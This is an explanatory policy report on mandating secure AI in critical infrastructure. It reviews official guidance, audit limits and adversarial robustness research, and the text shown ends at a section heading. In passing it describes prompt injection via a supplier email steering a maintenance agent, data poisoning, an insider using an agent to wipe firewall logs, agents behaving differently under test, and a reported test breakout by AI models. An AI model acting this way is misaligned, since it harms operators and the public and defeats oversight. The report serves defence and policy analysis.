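# Requiring Secure AI in Critical National Infrastructure, and Whether It Can Be Done Now

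## Critical infrastructure, the AI used in it, and what "secure" means

Critical national infrastructure usually means the facilities, systems and services whose loss would seriously harm a country, such as those that provide electricity, water, transport, health care and communications. An operator is the company or public body that runs one of these services and chooses which AI to use in it. A vendor supplies the operator with an AI model, or with a product or service that contains one. Operators have used some forms of AI for decades, and since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 some have added systems built on language models, which take in and produce text. Governments now have to decide whether to require operators by law to use only AI systems that are securely designed and deployed.

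That question is partly political and partly technical. A parliament can require operators to use secure AI, but the requirement helps only if somebody can supply it. Otherwise, it either acts as a ban on AI in those services or pushes everyone to call insecure systems secure. If vendors can already supply secure AI at a bearable price, the case for not requiring it is much weaker. Both parts of the question depend on what "secure" means, and people who argue about the policy often mean different things by it.

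### Which services, and the machines that run them

Britain officially defines critical national infrastructure as the assets, systems, networks and essential workers whose loss or compromise could do major harm to essential services, or could significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. This definition appears on the *Contact Us* page of the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises operators on physical and personnel security. The American definition dates from shortly after the attacks of September 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), it covers systems and assets so vital that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health.

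The British and American sector lists mostly overlap. NPSA's page gives the number of sectors as 13 but lists 14, probably because NPSA added data centres, which the UK government designated in 2024, to an older text. The United States has 16, all listed in *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the American government. Twelve sectors match closely. Britain also includes space and data centres, while the United States includes dams, commercial facilities, critical manufacturing and information technology.

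Picking out the critical sites inside a sector is much harder. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American national database of critical assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. A later priority list had 1,404 assets in May 2021. Any legal duty on "critical infrastructure" raises the same problem, since somebody has to decide whether a small town's waterworks is covered. Private companies also own much of the infrastructure, so a government that wants it secured has to persuade, pay or compel them.

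Waterworks and power stations, unlike offices, rely on operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. NIST, the American standards institute, sets out the differences in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). The main concern in a plant is people's safety, followed by the process itself, whereas in an office it is data. An office can tolerate a short outage, but even a momentary one may be unacceptable in a plant, so restarting a misbehaving computer may not be an option.

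Age makes this worse. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while operational technology commonly runs for 10 to 15 and sometimes longer. Before an operator installs a software update, both the vendor and the operator have to test it thoroughly, and the operator has to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. Some of these machines run operating systems that vendors no longer patch, and some lack the memory for encryption or even proper logs. An AI model that its vendor retires after a year or two is a poor match for a controller that should still be running in 2040.

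### The AI that operators use

Machine-learning models that do one narrow job are the oldest kind and the closest to the equipment. They forecast demand, spot a pump that is about to fail, or help set a process. CISA, the American infrastructure-security agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all. The paper sorts uses of AI by plant level, from sensors and valves at the bottom to business networks at the top. Some modern controllers near the bottom run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads. Higher up, models look for early signs of equipment trouble and predict maintenance needs. Any such model whose output influences physical equipment is a learned controller.

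Language models are mostly used at the top level, in the office, sometimes with data exported from the plant. A typical use is an assistant that answers questions or tidies records. *AI Reg Lab* (2026), from the British energy regulator Ofgem, examines a pilot of a generative system to classify an energy company's old asset data and fill the gaps, partly with synthetic data. The system does not control any equipment, but an invented value in an asset record can mislead an engineer who later relies on it.

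An AI agent takes actions through software tools, often over many steps and without anyone approving each one. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, reports in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that some companies are exploring agents at battery, solar and wind farms, and that AI is moving into the control loop. He doesn't say how many companies, and he has a reason to emphasize the risks because Dragos sells monitoring for such plants. But the UK government writes in its 2026 plan for AI in clean energy that autonomous grid operation is neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world.

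Operators also use AI inside security products, which is easy to overlook because they buy it as security rather than as AI. Some of it is old. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports that software has scanned security logs for anomalies since the 1990s. Security AI also acts on its own more than it used to. In a 2026 survey of 600 infrastructure security staff for the security firm Bridewell, reported by Computer Weekly, 36% of organisations used AI to automate their response to incidents. Equipment makers build AI into their devices too, so an operator can acquire it without deciding to, and CISA warns that some of these devices may need an internet connection to work.

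An imaginary water company with three AI systems illustrates the differences. A dosing model reads the flow, temperature and cloudiness of the incoming water and advises control-room staff how much treatment chemical to add. An assistant built on a language model answers staff questions from the equipment manuals. A maintenance agent reads e-mail from suppliers and changes maintenance orders without anyone approving each change. For example, if a supplier writes that a bearing will arrive two weeks late, the agent moves the pump's service back two weeks.

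### How many operators use it

Nobody knows precisely how much AI critical infrastructure uses. The best official surveys cover businesses in general. ONS, the British statistics office, found that about 35% of firms with ten or more staff used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. Language models were the most common type, used by 18% of firms, while 12% used machine learning on data. But the survey had a response rate of 26.7% and excludes energy supply, finance, public health care and government, which are among the most relevant sectors here. It also counts a firm where one person summarises documents with AI the same as a firm that runs its plant with AI. Only 10% of the firms using AI described their use as extensive.

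The British technology ministry (DSIT) got a lower figure a year earlier. Its *AI Adoption Research*, based on interviews from February to May 2025, found that 16% of firms with five or more staff used AI, and only 7% of those had agents. In transport and storage, 90% of firms neither used AI nor planned to. DSIT grouped energy with farming, mining and manufacturing, and excluded health care and public administration. The interviewers spoke to whoever oversaw technology, so they would also have missed staff who use a chatbot without telling anyone.

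American and European figures have similar limits. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. These figures are not a continuation of the earlier series because the bureau changed its question in November 2025 from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). For infrastructure, it matters which functions use AI. NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the same census survey, found AI concentrated in sales, marketing and strategy, with less in production and distribution. In the European Union, 20% of firms with ten or more staff used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat figures reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses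 use AI technologies*.

*Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, an academic paper from 2023, surveyed a random sample of 49 large American water utilities and found that 12 (24%) had used some form of AI, none of it as a fully integrated and continuing application. Random sampling makes the result much more reliable than a survey of a vendor's mailing list, but with 49 utilities the true share could be anywhere from roughly 15% to 38%, and the survey is now old.

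Newer evidence on AI use in the water sector is conflicting. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a trade survey of 100 professionals, called AI adoption "almost nonexistent". Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) says industrial AI in utilities is no longer experimental, but Cisco sells the networks such AI runs on. A finding from the American Water Works Association (AWWA) may be more useful for policy: 49% of respondents to its 2026 industry survey said they had no policy governing AI use.

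AI is probably fairly common in operators' office work and still rare in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. Crichton and colleagues reviewed American government reports and other literature in 2024 and found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology, but in many reports it was hard to tell what kind of AI an operator had. Lee's account suggests that this is changing. A legislator who drafts a mandate today can't know how many systems it will cover.

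### How these systems fail

Ordinary hacking still works on all of these systems. Someone who steals the password to the maintenance agent's account can change the orders directly, without knowing anything about AI. But AI also adds its own kinds of failure.

The dosing model is vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a model gets them wrong. An intruder who can shift the cloudiness readings by amounts too small for staff to notice might push the recommended dose far from the correct one. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model makes errors, either in general or only on a chosen trigger. If someone doctored last year's sensor logs, the dosing model could work correctly in every trial and fail on one rare combination of readings.

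Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the model will read it and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction. A supplier's e-mail to the water company might contain an instruction, perhaps invisible to a human reader, for the agent to cancel an inspection. The assistant is also exposed if an outsider can alter a manual, but it can only give bad answers, while the agent can change the orders.

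An attacker can also alter a model, a software library or an update in the supply chain, before it reaches the operator, and the delivery will look normal. Or the attacker can steal the model. Theft endangers the operator as well as the vendor, because the thief can rehearse attacks on the copy without setting off alarms. The model may also hold traces of the operator's data. CISA warns that pressure, flow or voltage readings, which would otherwise soon lose their value, can persist in a model trained on them and reveal how a plant behaves.

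AI can also fail without an attacker. A model drifts, becoming less accurate, when conditions no longer resemble its training data, as would happen if the water company began drawing from a different river. A language model can state a plausible falsehood about a valve. The agent might merge two maintenance orders that look like duplicates and leave a pump unserviced. False alarms tire the staff who answer them, and staff who rely on AI for years may forget how to run the plant manually. CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, citing unreliability without mentioning attackers.

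### Security and safety

The word "secure" doesn't cover that last group of failures. CISA distinguishes security, which means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems, from safety, which concerns physical harm to people or property. MITRE cites a similar NIST definition, under which an AI system is secure if its protections prevent unauthorised access and use. The dosing model could meet that definition and still advise a harmful dose, because drift can occur without any unauthorised access or use.

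In practice, people confuse AI safety with AI security. Crichton and colleagues ran a workshop with government, researchers and five infrastructure sectors, and reported that the blurred line between the two makes risks harder to manage. Organisations were unsure how to combine NIST's guidance on AI risk with its guidance on cybersecurity. A law that failed to separate safety from security would leave operators unsure whether an AI system's error breached it when no attacker was involved.

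An attack on the plant's dosing model is a security failure, and it becomes a safety failure if the wrong dose reaches customers. Security and safety can also conflict. A screen that locks after three wrong passwords is good security in an office, but it is dangerous in a control room during an emergency. NIST's guide states that any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable.

Some protections serve both. Many chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors and logic that brings the process to a safe state when readings cross fixed limits, whatever caused them to. Engineers often keep it independent of the main controls so that a fault in those controls can't disable it. A fallback, meaning a simpler and trusted way of running the service when the AI fails or someone switches it off, also works regardless of the cause.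 Lee would also have operators keep a fallback in case an AI vendor goes out of business overnight.

"Securely designed and deployed" is a stricter requirement than "secure". A system is secure by design if its makers treated security as a requirement from the start rather than leaving it for the customer to add. Secure deployment means installing, connecting, limiting and monitoring the system so that its weaknesses cannot cause serious harm. That includes harm from a plain error, so the deployment requirement also covers safety.

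### Three readings of "only secure AI"

If a law allowed operators to use only secure AI, an inspector could ask the water company for assurance, meaning evidence that an outsider can check. The evidence required would depend on how one reads the law.

Under the process reading of "secure", the vendor and the operator must show that they followed a prescribed procedure: they assessed threats, controlled access, recorded where the model came from and planned for incidents. Official guidance mostly describes procedures of this kind. An inspector can check the paperwork for any kind of AI, including kinds that don't exist yet. But the evidence is about what people did rather than the system itself, so a vendor can carry out every step carefully and still deliver an agent that follows instructions in a malicious email.

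Under the test reading, the system itself has to pass stated tests. This is better evidence, but its strength depends on the number of tests. If the water company's assistant answers all 3,000 test questions correctly, a rule of thumb is that one can be 95% confident its failure rate is below three divided by the number of tests, or one in a thousand. If staff ask 200 questions a day, it could still give a wrong answer every five days on average. The calculation also assumes that the test questions are a fair sample of the real ones. That may be roughly true for honest staff, but not for an attacker, who searches for an input that works, however rare it is. A good test score is therefore much better evidence about accidents than about attacks. If the testers also attacked the system, the score is some evidence about attackers too, but only those no more skilled than the testers.

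The guarantee reading is the strictest. It requires certainty that the system will not fail in stated ways for any input in a defined range. The model itself doesn't have to provide this guarantee. The water company can put an ordinary controller between the dosing model and the pump, one that ignores any advised dose outside fixed limits. If the controller is sound and nobody can tamper with it, the pump stays within the limits even if an attacker takes over the model completely. The guarantee is narrow, because a dose inside the limits can still be wrong for today's water. Someone also has to choose which failures to rule out. MITRE gave similar advice in 2023, when it recommended defining the unacceptable consequences before deciding whether to use AI for a function at all.

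Whether secure AI is achievable now depends on which of these meanings of "secure" the law uses. The water company and its vendors could meet the process reading for all three systems, given enough money and time. The test reading looks manageable for the assistant and the dosing model, but the agent's test result covers only the attacks its testers thought of. Under the guarantee reading, the company can cap the dose and block the agent's account from accessing orders for safety-critical pumps, but these limits don't guarantee that the agent will correctly change the orders it is allowed to change.

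## What official guidance asks of developers and operators

In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, and most later official advice on secure AI builds on it. The guidelines cover four stages, which CISA summarises as design, development or procurement, deployment, and operation. They ask designers to consider security from the beginning, developers to use secure methods, and buyers to choose vendors who do the same. Whoever deploys the system should restrict its connections and check that it works as intended, and someone should then keep patching and monitoring it. Most of this is ordinary good practice for software. Nineteen international partners endorsed the guidelines, but a list of good practices is hard to audit against, so the British government set out to turn them into something more exact.

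### The British code and the European standard

The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. It planned from the start to use the code as the draft of an international standard. According to DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, 80% of the 123 respondents to a consultation supported that plan.

ETSI, a European standards body, first published the standard in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. On 8 December 2025 it adopted the text as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025). As a result, national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. The provisions repeat the British code almost word for word, and DSIT (2025) promised to update the code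 to match the standard.

Both texts assign most duties to three groups. A developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A system operator installs one in its own infrastructure, or does so for a client under contract. A data custodian controls who may use the data and keeps it intact. One company can have all three roles. The imaginary water company is the system operator for its dosing model, assistant and maintenance agent. If its own engineers trained the dosing model, it is also a developer.

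The UK government considers firms that sell models without developing or deploying them unlikely to be within the scope of the AI code, and refers them to a general code for software. An operator that buys through such a reseller may therefore have a contract only with a company that has no duties under the AI code.

The standard has 13 principles, which ETSI (2025) divides into 72 provisions. ETSI uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall", and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

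| Principle | Falls mainly on | With a requirement | Recommendation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats | Developers, system operators, data custodians | 4 | 1 |
| 2. Design for security as well as performance | Developers, system operators | 8 | 1 |
| 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, system operators | 5 | 2 |
| 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, system operators | 1 | 4 |
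| 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, system operators, data custodians | 6 | 1 |
| 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, system operators | 5 | 1 |
| 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, system operators, data custodians | 6 | 0 |
| 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | 3 | 3 |
| 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, system operators | 2 | 4 |
| 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Mostly system operators | 4 | 1 |
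| 11. Maintain updates and patches | Developers, system operators | 2 | 2 |
| 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, system operators | 1 | 3 |
| 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, system operators | 2 | 0 |

ETSI's requirements are weakest where an infrastructure operator would probably want them most. System operators must keep logs, for example, but ETSI only recommends analysing them. It also only recommends using independent security testers, being able to restore a known good state, and building in the means for human oversight. Staff training in AI security, by contrast, is mostly required.

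The evidence needed to prove compliance varies a lot between provisions. One provision that is easy to check requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they hand over. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. An auditor at the water company could compute the hash of the installed dosing model and compare it with the published one in a few minutes. A match shows that nobody altered the file on its way from the developer, but not whether the developer trained the model on poisoned data. If the assistant runs on its vendor's computers, the company has no file to check.

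It takes more work to audit the provision that limits an AI system to the permissions it needs on other systems and requires a risk assessment of those permissions. The auditor could ask for the risk assessment, list what the maintenance agent's account is allowed to do, and compare that list with the account's logged activity, which would easily reveal unused permissions. But whether the agent needs permission to reschedule work on safety-critical pumps depends on how the company has defined the agent's job, so a company that defines the job broadly can justify broad permissions.

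ETSI also requires developers and system operators to ensure that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". It doesn't specify which attacks, how skilled the attacker is or how often the system may fail. The agent's vendor could show the auditor its threat analysis and the results of tests by hired attackers, which would prove that it made an effort and that some attacks failed. No available document would prove that the agent withstands prompt injection in general.

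ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls are in place. Another provision requires developers to tell system operators about threats the developers cannot resolve, and requires operators to tell users. Read strictly, the standard forbids the sale of an agent that can't withstand attack, but it also sets out what the vendor must do when selling one. An auditor would have to decide which provision prevails, and would probably accept a warning as sufficient, since few language-model products could pass otherwise.

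### The 2025 guidance for industrial plants

ETSI wrote its standard for AI systems in general. The guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published on 3 December 2025 covers only operational technology and is written for infrastructure operators. It has four principles, and the advice under them is far more concrete than the principles.

Under the first principle, operators should understand the AI they install, verify that its makers designed it securely, and agree with the manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator on who is responsible for what. Much of the rest concerns staff, whom CISA asks to check the AI's output against something independent, such as a second sensor or their own senses, and to stay able to run the equipment without the AI. At the water company, that might mean testing a sample of the water before accepting an unusual dose.

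The second principle is to consider whether to use AI in the plant, starting with whether an established technology would do the job. CISA gives a made-up example of an operator that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The project should cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and may not push data traffic above 80% of the network's capacity. The example sets no numerical targets for the model's errors, requiring only that false alarms be "rare" and the detection of failures "reliable".

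CISA recommends that the plant push data outward to the AI system, which should have no standing connection back in. Where data has to reach the business network, it recommends one-way transfer through a staging area that staff can audit. An attacker who took over a maintenance model on the business network would then get some sensor readings but no route to the plant's pumps. This arrangement suits AI that only advises people, but a model that adjusts a pump itself needs a path into the plant, so the operator can't protect it this way.

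CISA also tells operators to keep sensitive data away from AI models where they can, especially models hosted by outsiders. Network diagrams, asset inventories and logic diagrams deserve particular protection because they stay useful to an attacker for years. But an AI assistant for engineers is more useful when it can read more of these documents.

The advice on vendors is mostly about contracts. An operator should get its vendor to disclose which AI features a product contains, where the model runs and which software components it includes. The contract should govern the vendor's use of the operator's data and require the vendor to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, which goes beyond the usual duty to disclose security holes. CISA suggests asking whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, and wants the operator to control when AI features are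 on. A national grid company can probably get such terms. A small waterworks that buys pumps from a multinational may have to accept the standard contract, and guidance to operators doesn't change that.

Under its third principle, governance and assurance, CISA recommends including AI in the audits and risk assessments that operators already carry out. It advises testing AI first on dedicated equipment, then in realistic trials with real hardware, and finally in the live plant. CISA acknowledges that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, that AI decisions are hard to trace for an audit, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required of plants. It lists ETSI's specification among the leading standards but leaves operators to work out how much of it applies to a plant.

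The fourth principle concerns oversight and failure. CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. When a model only makes recommendations, staff can review them through their existing procedure for approving changes. When a model acts on equipment directly, CISA warns that a problem can escalate before anyone notices, and suggests safety thresholds or second sensors that bring a person back into the decision. That person needs enough time to act and enough knowledge to disagree with the model, and CISA also warns that reliance on AI erodes that knowledge.

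A fallback depends less on anyone's alertness. CISA wants every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and wants operators to decide in advance what level of performance triggers the switch. It also asks them to add the new ways the AI can fail to their safety procedures and incident plans.

CISA's advice against letting language models make safety decisions is the closest the guidance comes to a ban. It appears in a table of risks, under reliability, and the words "almost certainly" leave room for exceptions. The agencies also don't define a safety decision. Shutting off a chlorine supply is obviously one, but so, arguably, is the water company's agent postponing a relief valve inspection by two weeks, even though that looks like routine scheduling.

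### Guidance on agents in 2026

The December guidance contains little specific to agents. On 1 May 2026, six agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, as CISA (2026) announced. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, co-wrote and hosts it. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also report that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence, so some organisations have apparently gone further than the agencies advise.

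One example in the guidance shows why permissions matter so much. A company gives an agent broad write access to the file system so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider without administrator rights asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, so the insider gets rid of the evidence without stealing a password or exploiting a software flaw.

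To prevent this, the agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, credentials that expire when the job is done, and a fixed list of approved tools. No agent should be able to change its own privileges. A person should approve any action that would do serious harm or be hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators should decide in advance which actions those are. Requests to delete logs should wait for human review.

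The water company's maintenance agent works without such approval, so it would not comply with this advice. Under it, the company could let the agent reschedule the painting of a fence, but a person would have to approve any change to a pump inspection. The company would lose some of the labour savings that made the agent attractive.

Later guidance has mostly repeated these points. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's systems, ASD (2026), the centre's parent agency, restated the advice to start with lower-risk uses and widen an agent's autonomy only as assurance improves. It still encouraged organisations to adopt AI for cyber defence. In October, NIST, CISA and the American National Security Agency turned to incident response. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that they listed ten voluntary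 practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents involving rogue agents.

### What an auditor could check

Auditors can already check much of this guidance. ETSI's standard requires an inventory of AI assets, a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities, logs, and tested plans for incidents and recovery, and an auditor can confirm that each exists. A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to evaluate AI systems against the standard. These checks treat "secure" as following a process, so a system could pass them and still be vulnerable to attack.

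CISA's advice on plant design allows stronger checks because an inspector can test the system directly. The inspector can try to connect to the plant from the office network, switch off an AI feature and see whether it stays off, or ask staff to run the process on the fallback for a shift. The results are valid even if nobody understands the model or an attacker controls it. Unfortunately, CISA's design measures are in advice to operators and not among the ETSI standard's requirements.

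Other provisions call for judgement. ETSI requires "proportionate" protection for confidential training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The agencies restrict agents to "low-risk" tasks. Inspectors in other fields routinely interpret such terms, usually with the help of precedents, but there are few precedents so far for AI in infrastructure. A more serious problem is that ETSI lets system operators choose their controls according to cost and "their corporate risk tolerance". That is reasonable for a shop whose chatbot may embarrass it, but if a water company's AI fails, the harm falls largely on customers, who had no say in the board's risk tolerance. A regulator could set the tolerance instead, but the standard doesn't provide for that.

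Some provisions set goals that nobody knows how to meet, or how to show have been met. These include withstanding attacks in general and explaining a model's decisions. CISA recommends tools for explaining decisions, but calls it an open question whether they would be adequate for operational technology. The agencies are most pessimistic about agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners write that slight rewording can change the results of existing evaluations, that these evaluations only partly capture real conditions, and that the resulting gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Agents may also behave differently when tested. The agencies therefore advise assuming that an agent may behave unexpectedly, and deploying it so that people can contain and reverse any damage.

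A standard can replace a goal that auditors can't confirm with a requirement they can verify, as ETSI's does for data poisoning. ETSI notes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It requires them to record where their public training data came from and how they obtained it, rather than to ensure that the data is clean. If someone later reports that a website was poisoned, the developer can check whether the model was trained on it. These records give much weaker protection than clean data would.

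Audits of AI also go out of date quickly. ETSI (2026) argues that one-time checks are no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining, and has published TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuous assessment. Yet its baseline standard only recommends a new security test after a major update. It requires a new threat analysis when somebody changes a setting, but an analysis is cheaper and reveals less than a test.

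### Uptake, and why the guidance is voluntary

Estonia has formally adopted the European Standard as EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), valid since 31 December 2025. EVS, the national standards body, lists no directive or regulation connected with it, so an Estonian operator can ignore it unless a contract or another law refers to it. AI Standards Hub, a British body that promotes the use of standards, expects the European Standard to help organisations write supplier requirements and produce evidence for audits. That expectation doesn't show how many operators have used it in these ways.

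The consultation figures don't show this either. Between 83% and 90% of respondents supported each of the draft's principles, but they had chosen to respond, and endorsing a voluntary principle didn't commit them to anything. About half of the respondents to the AWWA's survey had no AI policy, which suggests that many water utilities are far from meeting the standard's 72 provisions, though the survey didn't ask about it.

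Official guidance gives little explanation of why it is voluntary. It is voluntary partly because some of the agencies that publish it cannot issue binding rules. NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* describes the centre as part of government but not a policy department or a regulator. CISA and its partners state that their guidance imposes no requirements and overrides no existing ones. Making any of it binding would take legislation, such as Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill or the European Union's AI Act.

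The British government has a policy department but still chose a voluntary code. In *Government publishes Code of Practice for Cyber Security of AI* (2025), the law firm Stevens & Bolton links this choice to a wider preference for encouraging innovation and avoiding restrictive legislation. The government also wanted other countries to adopt the same requirements, and they can agree more easily on a text without legal force.

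The technical gaps are a better argument for holding back on legislation. If agencies think it is nearly impossible to validate an agent reliably, a law can hardly require it. But this argument applies only to provisions that nobody can verify, so it doesn't justify leaving an asset inventory, a one-way data link or a working fallback to an operator's discretion.

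## Learned controllers in physical plant, and what can be proved about them

Official guidance is pessimistic about validating AI agents, but there is more hope for narrow models. The water company's dosing model takes three readings and outputs one number. An engineer can write down which readings are possible and which doses would be harmful, then try to prove that the model never gives a harmful dose. Models in the electricity grid often take hundreds of numbers, but the same approach works for some of them. Most such models come without proof, though, and recent experiments suggest that attackers could mislead some of them.

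### Misleading grid models

After a blackout, a grid company reconnects customers in stages. It has to forecast how much power each group will draw, because local generators must be able to supply it. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) simulated an attack on these forecasts. They trained two types of neural network on hourly load and weather data for American homes and commercial buildings. They then planned the recovery of a standard 123-node test network that faults had split into four microgrids, which are small sections that run on their own generators. The simulated attacker could alter weather data on its way from an outside provider and query the forecasting model, but didn't know the model's design or parameters.

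One microgrid recovered fully despite the attack. In the other three, the plan failed at the second or third stage, which left about 1%, 22% and 81% of the load without power. Altering four weather values was enough to cause the failure in the worst-hit microgrid. In a run with eight altered values, the total forecast for that microgrid was 2,822 kilowatts and the actual load was 2,844, an error of only 22 kilowatts, or less than 1%. One stage earlier, the same microgrid had absorbed an error of 21 kilowatts because the limit on how quickly its generators could raise their output did not yet apply.

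The simulation tests a fixed plan, and the 81% measures how badly that plan fails. Real control-room staff might notice the shortfall and change the plan, so customers might get their power back sooner. The study also makes the strong assumption that an outsider can query a grid company's forecasting model. Two of the best defences don't involve AI. The company could reject weather data that lacks a valid cryptographic signature, and it could hold back more generating capacity for the later stages, as Chao and colleagues recommend.

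In a second experiment, an attacker with more knowledge did less damage. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, trained a network with 374,000 parameters to forecast German electricity prices, using data from 2023 and 2024. Factories use such forecasts to shift production to cheap hours. The attacker knew the model completely, but when the changes to its inputs were small enough to escape notice, the simulated factories still kept about 90% of what they gained from flexible production. A factory's schedule must stay within the limits of its process, so a false forecast costs money without pushing the process outside those limits. The two studies measure different kinds of harm, but they suggest that what stands between the model and the equipment can matter more than how much the attacker knows.

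A protection relay disconnects a power line when it detects a fault, and some researchers want learned models to make that decision. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) criticises the usual accuracy scores because they treat two different errors alike. A missed fault leaves a faulty line connected, while a false alarm disconnects healthy equipment. A high accuracy score can also still mean frequent errors. A detector that checks a line every ten milliseconds and is right 99.999% of the time makes an error about every 17 minutes.

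Much of the research on these detectors concerns accidental failures. *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues, 2025) tests models with missing, noisy or degraded sensor data. *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (2026) examines models that work at one relay and fail at another. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) lists resistance to deliberate attack among the priorities for future research.

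A common defence is to include attacked examples in the training data. According to Kortmann and Cramer, earlier studies found that this made solar and wind forecasts more robust but less accurate. It also offers no guarantee against an attack that the trainers didn't think of. Stronger attackers have broken many such defences in image recognition, so researchers looked for defences with proofs.

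### Certified robustness from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that works for any classifier, meaning any model that sorts its inputs into classes. The dosing model gives a number, so the water company would first have to make it choose between bands, such as a low, medium or high dose. The company then adds random noise to the readings, runs the model, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The band that comes up most often is the answer. That answer stays the same for any change to the original readings smaller than

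R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

R is the certified radius. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and σ is its standard deviation. pA is the probability that the model gives its most common answer on noisy readings, and pB is the probability that it gives its second most common. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below with probability p.

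Suppose σ is 0.25, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each reading. If the company has scaled its readings so that one unit is a typical day's variation, an attacker who alters only the cloudiness must shift it by at least 0.32 of that variation to change the answer. An attacker who shifts all three readings equally must shift each by at least about 0.18.

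The proof uses the fact that the cloud of noisy readings around the true values overlaps heavily with the cloud around slightly altered values, so a small shift can take only a limited amount of probability away from the leading answer. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst possible model for a given shift. In the example, a shift of 0.32 would cut the leading answer's probability from 90% to exactly 50% in that model, so the answer stays ahead after any smaller shift. The proof requires only the probabilities and the noise level, so it applies to a network of any size. Nobody can certify a larger radius from those facts alone.

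In practice, the company can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty. Even if 1,000 noisy runs all gave the same answer, the company could only be 99.9% confident that pA was at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 0.62. A thousand runs are feasible for a dose that changes over minutes, but much harder for a protection relay, which has to decide within milliseconds.

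Noise also makes the model less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3. The classifier for the larger radius needed four times as much noise, and its ordinary accuracy was 44%, compared with 67% for the other classifier.

Smoothing guarantees that the model's answer won't change if its input changes by less than 0.32, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. If the dosing model wrongly chooses a low dose for very cold water, smoothing can certify that dose. An attacker who controls a sensor also has no reason to keep changes to the input within 0.32.

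### Proving properties of small networks

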